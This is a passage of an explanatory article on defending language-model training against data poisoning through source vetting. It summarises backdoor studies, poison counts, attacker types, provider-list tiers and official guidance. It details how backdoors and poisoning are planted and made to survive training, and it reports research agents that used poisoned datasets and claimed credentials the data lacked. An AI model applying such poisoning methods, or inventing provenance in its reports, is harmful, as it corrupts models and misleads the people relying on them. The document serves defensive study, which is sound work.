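# Defending against data poisoning by checking data sources: provider lists, sampling rules and provenance records

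## What data poisoning needs, and what a source check can establish

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can get examples into the training set has some influence over the model, even without access to it or the computers that run it. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, largely on text written by strangers, including billions of web pages, licensed archives and example conversations from outside firms. A common first defence is to check where the data come from. The developer keeps a provider list (a list of sources whose data it will accept, or accept with fewer checks), inspects a sample from each source, and verifies that the files received match the vetted files. A source is whatever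 unit the developer vets, such as a web domain, a company, a published dataset or a user account. A source check is any test of where data came from or who handled them, and it does not test the trained model.

Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) throughout an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as answering questions or declining dangerous requests. Many developers add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Poisoned data can enter at any stage. Anyone with a website may be able to get text into the pretraining data. Fewer people handle the fine-tuning examples, but each example has more effect on the model.

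Attackers may have different aims. The crudest is general damage. If someone scrambles the labels in a collection of handwritten digits, a program that learns from the collection misreads digits of every kind. A targeted error is narrower. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed short passages praising one brand over its rival (Citroën over Renault, for instance) into pretraining text, and the resulting models leaned towards that brand. A backdoor is misbehaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small open model to answer most prompts containing the name Michael in German and all others in English. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because their prompts do not contain the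 trigger.

### How many poisoned items an attack needs

Researchers used to measure the strength of a poisoning attack by its poisoning rate, the share of all items that are poisoned. If an attack's success depends on that rate, larger training sets are harder to poison. For example, an attack that needs 0.1% of the text would take 260 million poisoned tokens in a training set of 260 billion, and the attacker would have to write them and get them past the developer's filters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

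The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models. The backdoor was harmless. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally at all other times.

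Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor's effect using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. An increase of 50 when the trigger was present already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents failed to implant the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them any better. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel the dilution, but they did not establish the mechanism.

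Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The group trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the size of the training set. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. This backdoor passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

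A curve fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo runs gives the attack's success rate as (2/n) raised to the power 0.9^β, where n is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. On that curve, an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers warn that other curves could fit the same points, so the exact formula deserves little weight. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. When the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

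The group planted two simple behaviours in pretraining, gibberish and language switching, because both can be measured before a model has learned to follow instructions. It tested language switching by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. That backdoor weakened slowly as the model continued training on clean text, and brief training on examples of German questions with English answers reduced it almost to zero. Those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, whereas safety training would do so only if it happened to cover what the backdoor produced. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model a complex policy of leaking data.

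### Replications and disputes from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder behaviour, making an agent (a model that issues commands on a computer) run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then put each through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning (training by reward for completed tasks). At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all three stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with the more effective of two triggers, about half of all attempts succeeded, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 92.7% of prompts.

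With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500, the best result after full training was success on 1.4% of prompts, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. So the 250-document figure does not carry over to this behaviour at these sizes.

Document counts are a little misleading here, however, because the documents differed in length. The poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues report imply documents of roughly 200 tokens, while those in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents therefore held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that had been enough to produce gibberish. The harder behaviour still barely appeared, though Hu and colleagues measured it after clean post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before any post-training.

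The same number of poisoned documents also produced different results in different models. With 50,000 documents and the same type of trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ran the command on 20.8% of prompts, while the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on two and a half times as much text, ran it on 0.8%. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, the larger model was more vulnerable. Each low-dose run used a single random seed, so the difference is not enough to support a theory.

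In published work on fine-tuning, attacks have needed between a few dozen and about a thousand poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in a set of 24,500 examples were poisoned, and the attack succeeded on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. Later preference training on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted at a lower rate, 0.5%.

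*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that a much higher minimum number of poisoned examples was needed to install a backdoor that made an agent add an unrequested action to a requested one. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when those examples made up 49% of the training set. Successful installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

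In these runs, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent usually began to misbehave without the trigger too, which makes the backdoor easy to notice. A large clean dataset can therefore help an attacker stay hidden.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can activate a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it didn't. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

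Their explanation is based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. Clean lists, which contain the task but not the name, lead training to link German to the name instead. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. This is a problem for anyone checking sources one at a time, because a developer could train a trial model on a supplier's delivery, find nothing wrong, mix the delivery with clean data and get a backdoor.

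One result contradicts the constant-number rule. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used thousands of short, innocuous answers to give models a general preference for a chosen country, person or religion. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A plausible reason is that this attack has no trigger. A backdoor is tied to a rare feature that clean data don't cover, while a general attitude competes with what the model learns from every clean answer. The experiment by Clarke and colleagues fits this explanation, since the effect vanished when they removed the name from the poisoned lists.

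These counts cover only items that reach the training set, and an attacker on the open web has to plant more than that. Graf and colleagues estimated how many more for comments left on other people's pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In their simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplying the three percentages gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a given page puts a comment in the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to land 250 documents. The researchers' own range is 100,000 to 1 million. They think automated posting could reach this scale, but they did not test it on live sites.

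Besides getting poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker needs their effect to survive fine-tuning. In the brand-preference experiment, with 0.1% poison, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did after pretraining, but only 2.6 points more often after clean fine-tuning.

A cautious developer can still plan around the low figures of a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining and a few dozen poisoned examples in fine-tuning, the smallest amounts at which some backdoor has worked in a published experiment. The more damaging behaviours have needed more poisoned data in experiments so far, but the developer cannot choose which behaviour an attacker will try.

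### A developer's intake

The largest model that Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. If documents in a corpus of that size average 1,680 tokens, the length of the study's poisoned documents, the corpus holds about 155 million documents. Web pages in general may well be shorter or longer. If 250 of the 155 million are poisoned, that is about one in 620,000, and a random sample of a few thousand documents will almost certainly miss them all.

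The pretraining text comes from an archive that the developer licenses from its owner, a crawl of the open web, and a snapshot of an online encyclopedia that anyone may edit. For fine-tuning, the developer buys 50,000 instruction examples, each a request with a model answer, from a vendor that employs people to write them. The developer also downloads an open model from a public repository and uses it to score crawled pages, so that the worst can be removed, and to write additional training examples, known as generated data. The downloaded model belongs in the intake as much as the archive does, even though it supplies no documents of its own, because it influences which pages stay in the corpus and writes some of the new model's training data.

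These inputs differ enormously in size. Graf and colleagues report that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages, and 0.067% from Wikipedia. If the developer's mix is at all similar, nearly all of the pretraining text will have come from strangers, even if the archive and the encyclopedia are clean.

The set of 50,000 purchased examples is tiny by comparison, and a few people could poison it. Ninety poisoned examples would be 0.18% of the set. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor commonly took effect at 1,000 poisoned examples, which would be 2% of the set, or one worker's output if fifty workers shared the job equally.

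### Four questions inside "is this source trusted?"

People who ask whether a source is trusted are usually asking several questions at once, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another.

Identity means who supplied the data. For a website, this is whoever controls the domain now, which may have changed since last year. For a dataset in a public repository, it means who uploaded the file and whether that person owns the account they used. A digital signature helps by providing cryptographic evidence that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. It doesn't reveal the holder's motives, and it is only as reliable as the owner's protection of the key.

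Integrity means that the training run uses the same data that the developer, or the organisation that compiled the dataset, examined earlier. The usual check compares cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file that change if even one byte changes. A match shows that the file has not changed since its hash was recorded, but a file that was already poisoned at that point will also match.

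The developer also has to judge the supplier's reliability, which means both its honesty and its ability to keep bad material out. Developers judge this from track record, contracts, references and whatever the supplier will disclose about its own controls. An honest vendor can still deliver poisoned data unknowingly if, for example, it uses fifty freelance writers and no second person reads their work.

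The last question is whether the content is harmless, regardless of who wrote it. A good answer would in principle make the other three questions unnecessary, but it is the hardest to get because text that harms a model can look harmless to a reader. Hu and colleagues had their best results with poison written as ordinary technical prose. Draganov and colleagues told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and in another test had a model paraphrase every answer in the set. None of the eleven defences they tried on the data reliably stopped the effect. The other three questions matter because reading the data cannot settle this one.

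An entry on a provider list normally records that someone checked the supplier's identity and reliability on a particular date, but staff tend to treat it as if it also covered the integrity and content of the data. For the developer's encyclopedia, that would be a mistake even if the listing is deserved. An editor can insert text into a well-run encyclopedia minutes before the scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot is taken before the text is corrected (frontrunning poisoning). If a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the content at an address can change after the dataset's maker vetted it and before the developer downloads it (split-view poisoning).

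Rejecting text only because its author can't be identified is also a mistake. An unidentified blogger may write good text, and a developer who required every page's author to be clearly identified would have to discard most of the web.

### Which question would expose which attacker

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attackers by their access. Their categories include people who can influence training data, people who can tamper with models and software on their way to the user, and insiders with privileged access. They also point out that "poisoning" alone is too loose a word, since what is poisoned may be a pretraining corpus, a set of fine-tuning examples or something else, each with its own defences. For a developer who checks sources, it helps to divide the attackers more finely and ask the four questions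 about each.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | Question that would expose the attack | What still looks in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page author | Publishes poisoned text on a personal site, or in comments on someone else's | Content | The site is genuine and nobody altered the page in transit |
| New owner of a domain | Takes over a lapsed web address and puts new material there | Identity: who controls the address now? Integrity, if a hash of the vetted page exists | The address is still on the provider list |
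| Vendor's worker | Slips poisoned examples in among honest ones | Reliability of the vendor's supervision; failing that, content | The vendor is genuine and the delivery arrived unaltered |
| Thief of a repository account | Replaces a dataset or model under the real maintainer's name | Integrity, against an earlier hash; identity, if the maintainer signs files with a key the thief lacks | The account's name, age and reputation |
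| Insider at the developer | Changes files after they have passed every intake check | Integrity, against records the insider cannot rewrite | Everything about the outside suppliers |

The page author is hard to catch by checking sources, because the stated source is accurate: the author owns the site and the text does come from it. There may also be no history from which to judge the author's reliability. A commenter is even harder to catch, since the developer may have vetted the site's owner without considering its visitors. Graf and colleagues note that current filtering mostly judges whole documents and does not separate a page's own text from what users have added. They propose removing comments or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

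A provider list can miss a change in a domain's ownership because it records the domain's name rather than who controls it. The danger is practical, since researchers cited by Graf and colleagues bought expired domains that published datasets still pointed to. Developers can check for this with fairly little effort, because changes of ownership and content both leave traces.

Souly and colleagues observe that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of poisoning the web. It still deserves attention because the fine-tuning experiments needed so few poisoned examples. A developer who vets only the contracting company has not checked the workers who write the examples.

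The account thief and the insider both exploit trust that somebody else earned. A reputation check helps the thief, because more people will download the replaced file without checking it if the maintainer has a good record. The developer in the example is exposed to this attack through the downloaded model, and replacing that model could affect both the filtering of the crawl and every generated example. A hash stored next to the file does not protect against an insider, who can change both. Natanzi and Tang list separation of duties, audit logs and approval workflows among the relevant defences, all of which are ways to stop any one person from altering both the data and the records.

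The developer can ask the vendor all four questions about the purchased examples, because the vendor has a name, a contract and a payroll. For the crawl, the developer can at best ask about the identity and reliability of a domain, and a single domain may contain text from anyone who ever left a comment on it.

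## Deciding which data providers to trust

To make a provider list, a developer first needs an inventory of inputs, because one team may not know what another has downloaded. The inventory records each input's source, who brought it in and which models were trained on it. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) revised in January 2025, advises developers to record the source of their data and which version of a model used them.

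A line in the inventory does not have to become a single entry on the provider list. The crawl may contain pages from millions of domains, so a single entry for it would be meaningless.

### Drawing up the entries

Each entry in the provider list may cover a domain, a publisher with several domains, a platform or one account on a platform. A sensible choice is the largest unit in which a single party decides what appears. A newspaper group that edits all its own sites can be one entry, but a blogging service cannot, even if every blog shares its domain name, because each blogger decides what to publish. On a news site with open comments, the entry should cover only the articles, so the developer's software must be able to tell articles from comments.

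To decide whether a source qualifies, staff need to find out who controls it, who can add text without review, how quickly anyone corrects bad text, and whether the owner has a reason to mislead a model. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, lists citation counts and institutional affiliation as measures of authority. Both reflect a source's reputation, but a student could still upload a poisoned file to a reputable university's server.

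The developer then uses the answers to assign the source to a tier, which determines how much checking the source's data get. Four tiers would be enough for this developer.

| Tier | Who decides what appears | In the developer's intake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable | One named party, before publication | The licensed archive's own articles | Routine sample of each delivery |
| Moderated | Strangers write and others correct them, often afterwards | The encyclopedia | Larger sample, with extra attention to recent edits |
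| Open | Anyone | Most of the crawl, including comments | Content filters; only a random portion goes into training |
| Banned | An owner known to deceive crawlers | Any such site in the crawl | Discard |

The purchased examples belong in the top tier only if the vendor supervises the workers who write them.

An entry also needs the date of the decision, the evidence for it and a date for review. Otherwise an approval given when a site had no comment section still applies after the site adds one. Domains also lapse and change hands. The developer should settle the grounds for removal in advance, since it will be reluctant to drop a source that supplies a tenth of its text. Reasonable grounds are a change of owner, a new way for strangers to post, a poisoned item that reviewers trace to the source, or a supplier's refusal to answer questions. Removal affects only future collection, so text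 the developer has already taken from the source stays in the corpus until someone finds and deletes it.

### Permitted lists, ban lists and grades

If a developer collects data only from a list of approved sources, an attacker has to get text into one of them, which is usually harder than registering a domain. But the list gives no protection once an approved source starts supplying poisoned data, and it covers only a tiny fraction of the web.

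A developer who uses a ban list loses almost no data. However, the list stops only known attackers, and a banned site owner can return under a new domain name within a day.

Graded trust, as in the table, falls between the two. It helps against backdoors only if it reduces the number of poisoned documents that reach training, because that number mattered more than their share of the data in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Mixing a doubtful source with good ones therefore achieves little, but discarding part of it helps. If the developer keeps a random tenth of the pages in the open tier, it loses nine-tenths of that tier's text, but an attacker has to plant ten times as many pages to get the same number into training. By Graf and colleagues' figures for planted comments, the attacker would need 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000 to get 250 documents in.

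Grading providers can also make poisoning worse, because developers often repeat text from highly rated sources during training. They may therefore train the model several times on a poisoned page from a favoured encyclopedia.

### A reputable platform is not a reputable author

Encyclopedias, code hosts, forums and preprint servers have good reputations but publish text by people they know little about. The moderators of arXiv, a server for scientific papers that have not necessarily passed peer review, screen submissions for offensive language, plagiarism and unscientific content. A competent paper with invented results could pass this screening. A code host checks even less, since anyone can open an account and upload files, including files that aren't code.

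In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate moderated from exposed sources in The Pile, a public training corpus of 22 smaller collections. They judged 15 collections stable and seven vulnerable, based on how easily users could get misinformation into each if someone gathered it again today. The stable ones include biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed, court opinions, patents, European Parliament documents, arXiv and Wikipedia. The vulnerable ones are Common Crawl, GitHub, StackExchange, Hacker News, film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, and a second web crawl whose only quality control was votes on Reddit.

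The sources in the stable group are not equally well protected. Nobody can now alter a novel that Project Gutenberg took from a book printed before 1919, and a panel of experts reviewed every grant application in the US National Institutes of Health collection. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but it is in the same group because of its reputation for policing itself. The researchers concede that vandalism of obscure articles may go unnoticed and that a well-timed edit could get into a snapshot. They also count a pirate library of books as stable because its members voted on uploads and mostly joined by invitation. It would be better for a provider list to separate sources that are reviewed before publication from those that may only be corrected afterward, which remain open to frontrunning poisoning.

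Alber and colleagues then measured how medical misinformation in training data affects a model. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. They trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One model's training data was clean, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the data for the other six. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with much smaller shares of false articles. To test the models, they had them complete sentences about a medical concept, such as its risks or treatment, and people judged whether the completions could harm a patient.

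In a 4-billion-parameter model, the smallest share of poisoned tokens that significantly raised the rate of harmful completions was 0.001%. That is about a million tokens, or 1,700 articles of average length, which would have cost a few dollars to generate. The model gave bad advice to anyone who raised the subject, with no trigger needed.

The group tried three remedies on poisoned models: instructing them to follow evidence-based medicine, adding relevant PubMed abstracts to the prompt, and fine-tuning them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful completions. But these models had not learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies were unlikely to work.

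The training software inserted the false articles directly, so the experiment tests only what happens after poison has passed every source check and filter. The researchers did not vary the amount of clean text while keeping the number of false articles fixed, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on that number or on the articles' share of the training data. If medical falsehoods work like the general attitudes that Draganov and colleagues planted, the effect depends on the share, and adding genuine medical text would help.

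PubMed supplies most of the mentions of medical concepts in The Pile, and Common Crawl supplies a considerable part of the rest. This suggests grading data by topic as well as by source. A developer could take medical text only from the accountable tier and still accept open-web pages about football or cooking, where a planted falsehood would do less damage. The developer would need a classifier to recognise medical pages, and the classifier would miss some.

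### Downloads, stars and citations

When staff know nothing about a source, they tend to look at how many other people use it. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, studied AI agents that face the same choice when looking for research data. The agents fetched data for analysis, not to train a model, but an agent picking a dataset from a public repository has much the same information as a developer adding one to a provider list.

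The researchers copied real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They altered each copy to support a false conclusion, wrote a misleading description of it, and put the copies on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. They then gave three commercial agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) research questions that did not mention any dataset. The repositories looked public to the agents but were private, so the false data reached nobody else.

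The agents downloaded the poisoned copy in 84% of 450 runs. In just under half of all runs, the final write-up repeated the false finding with no caveat. The agents flagged a problem in 6% of runs, and in most of those they blamed an honest mistake. Sometimes they claimed credentials that the data lacked. One agent wrote that a poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study (one whose researchers filed their plan in advance), though nothing in the data or the description supported this.

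More demanding research questions made the agents less likely to download the poisoned copy but had no reliable effect on how often they detected the poisoning. With a one-sentence question, they downloaded the poisoned copy in 91% of runs and drew a false conclusion in 61%. With a long question that asked for a critical analysis, these figures fell to 77% and 27%.

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 trials to test two defences. One was an instruction to behave as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other combined that instruction with an audit of each dataset. The agent had to look for credible papers that used the dataset, check its stars, downloads and citations, calculate simple statistics to find impossible or odd values, compare it with other datasets on the subject, and consider whether someone had manipulated it.

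| Share of runs in which the agent ... | One-sentence question only | With scientist instruction | With scientist instruction and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| used the poisoned data in its analysis | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| reported a false result, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| flagged the data as faulty or manipulated | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The scientist instruction made agents more hesitant about their conclusions, but they still analysed the poisoned data almost as often, and 16.7% of runs produced a false finding without a caveat. With the audit, agents usually rejected the data before using them, and no run produced a false finding without a caveat. The audit also advised against a legitimate dataset in three cases, each time because it contained real statistical oddities.

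The researchers always ran the five checks together, so no result shows how well popularity alone would have worked. They used a regression to estimate which checks best predicted a high-risk verdict. Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of about 648, meaning that a step up in that score multiplied the odds of a high-risk verdict by that amount. Statistical anomalies followed at 145, missing papers at 33, and stars and downloads at 30. Because the agent reached its verdict after seeing all five scores, these ratios describe how agents weighed the checks more than how well each check detects poison.

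The attack was also an easy test of popularity as a sign of trustworthiness, because it did not try to inflate the numbers for the poisoned copies, which sat in new accounts under pseudonyms. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that inflating them would be simple, since every platform they used except GitHub counts downloads by the dataset's own owner, and fake accounts can supply the rest. A developer should therefore give no credit for a high count. A low count is only weak evidence of poisoning, because every honest dataset starts with one.

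Comparison with independent data is harder to fake, and the developer can use it on its own sources. It suits factual claims and tables of figures, but it would not reveal a backdoor in ordinary prose, which may contain no false statements.

### Owners who poison their own pages

Some owners of data sources deliberately publish material that harms models trained on it. Identity and integrity checks do not catch them, so the developer has to consider the owner's motives.

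Artists have one of the clearest motives to poison training data. Alt and colleagues describe tools that make small changes to an artist's pictures so that an image generator trained on them cannot copy the artist's style. Other tools damage the model itself. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen prompt. People see nothing wrong with the altered pictures, so staff who inspect a sample by eye would approve it.

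Website owners can also feed decoys to crawlers, the programs that collect pages. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads crawlers that ignore a site's no-crawl request into a maze of machine-written pages. Cloudflare said that it aimed to waste the crawlers' time and that it based the pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. The pages would still add generated text of little value to a corpus. A developer can avoid such traps fairly easily by obeying no-crawl requests, which also keeps it away from owners who have said they do not want to be a source.

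A campaign called Poison Fountain has more hostile aims. In January 2026, The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reported that people who said they worked in the AI industry were urging website owners to link to a supply of poisoned training data. The article establishes the group's intention and method, but it includes no measurements of any model trained on the material, and developers' filters may well have removed much of it. The campaign is a problem for provider lists because participants may run ordinary sites with years of honest history.

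The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to reproduce Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite domains associated with the network.

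Those citations do not show that the network has poisoned any training data. Many chatbots search the web while answering and can cite pages published after the model finished training. To find an effect on training, researchers would have to turn off search and look for the network's claims in the model's answers. Even then, the model could have learned the same claims from other outlets. The cleanest test would compare two models trained on the same data, except that one model's data would leave out the network's pages.

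Controlled experiments, such as those by Graf and colleagues and by Alber and colleagues, show that planted text can change a model's output. But the researchers chose how much text to plant, and the evidence that chatbots cite the Pravda network doesn't include a count of its pages in any commercial training set. A developer still has good reason to ban the network's known domains, since it would lose nothing of value. It should also ban them from the search tool its chatbot uses, because a ban that covers only training data would not prevent the kind of citations already observed.

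### What a strict list costs

Dropping crawled pages can remove most of a developer's documents. If the developer's 155 million documents had the same mix as Dolma 3, which consists almost entirely of crawled pages, fewer than five million would remain. The loss in tokens could be smaller, since books and papers are longer than most web pages. A developer that allowed selected domains from the crawl would keep more, but it would have to vet each one.

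A strict list also changes what the model learns. If a developer removed the seven vulnerable collections from The Pile, the dataset would lose GitHub and StackExchange, which hold most of its code and programming advice, and the film and YouTube subtitles, which contain a lot of everyday speech. Many court opinions, patents and scientific papers would remain, but a model wouldn't learn from them how people talk about everyday problems.

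Models trained only on licensed text give some measure of how much restricting sources hurts performance. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text. It did poorly on kinds of writing that the corpus did not cover. Letting it look up passages in a separate store of other text closed about 90% of the gap to a model trained on The Pile, but this also brings back the less trusted text when the model answers.

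In a larger and more successful effort, *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. They were weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. This suggests that a model of modest size can be trained without unlicensed web text and perform only slightly worse, at least in English and by 2023 standards.

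Neither result measures how much worse a model gets when its data providers are chosen for security. A licence determines who may copy a text, regardless of who wrote it. The Common Pile contains public code, wikis and forum posts, much of it written by strangers. Excluding the strangers' work as well would leave less training data and probably make the models worse.

Providers are harder to vet in some languages and topics than in others. Staff who read only English cannot easily vet a Khmer news site, and a language with few established publishers may exist online mainly in forums, blogs and comments. Accountable publishers can also be hard to find for topics such as hobbies, local affairs and new software, where the best-informed people often write under pseudonyms. Requiring an accountable publisher in every case would remove a small part of the available English text and perhaps most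 of the available text in some other languages. Relaxing the rule for those languages is also risky, since an attacker could target the sources that are checked least.

A short list of trusted providers also gives each one more influence over the training data, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. If ten publishers supply everything, an attacker who compromises one of them controls data that the developer has decided to inspect lightly.

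### What official guidance recommends

Alt and colleagues tell developers to assess the credibility of every source and, ideally, to use only trustworthy ones. For ready-made datasets, they prefer those with a digital signature. They also recommend a diverse range of sources, to limit how much any one attacker can contribute. Strict selection tends to reduce diversity, but a developer can get some of both by vetting more sources and capping what it takes from each. To protect against backdoors, the cap should be a number of documents rather than a percentage, because a source that supplies 1% of a 155-million-document corpus contributes 1.55 million documents, and an attacker may need only 250. Even a low cap gives limited protection on the open web, because one attacker can own many domains.

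Alt and colleagues warn that risks may remain even after an organisation adopts every countermeasure listed in their guide.

*AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with two other US agencies and partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly advises organisations to use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible". For web crawls, however, the agencies call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They suggest relying on agreement between sites instead. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them.

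Requiring text to appear on several sites works for material that honest sites copy from each other, but it would discard most useful prose, which appears in only one place. The method also assumes that the sites are independent. A network such as Pravda, with many domains under common direction, can pass the check by publishing the same text on several of them. The developer would therefore have to count owners rather than domains, and owners are often hard to identify.

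NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet the data they collect not to use web-crawled datasets until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists. Companies that build large general-purpose models are unlikely to accept that, because so much of their text comes from crawls. NSA asks them to make every effort to filter out malicious and inaccurate data, but admits that it cannot yet prescribe precise methods and that filtering at this scale is a best-effort task. It also wants suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, though an honest supplier could sign such a certificate for a product that contains undetected poison.

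In the sheet, NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues undercut this recommendation as a defense against backdoors. More clean text may still dilute propaganda or false medical advice, but adding it doesn't justify accepting a source the developer would otherwise reject.

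## Sampling a source before and after collection

A source can deserve its place on a provider list and still contain bad data, so developers also inspect what it supplies. Because they can rarely read everything, they check a random sample of items and reject the source if too many fail. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, contains a sampling rule of this kind. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public. Its rule gives exact numbers, so we can calculate how it would perform against poisoning.

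### The Chinese rule and its predecessor

Before collecting data from a source, a developer must assess a random sample of the source's content. If more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect it. After collection, the developer samples the data from each source again and may not train on them if the share exceeds 5%. Staff may check the samples by hand, with keyword lists, or with classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories.

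"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. They include incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, false and harmful information, nine kinds of discrimination, intellectual property infringement, defamation and breaches of privacy.

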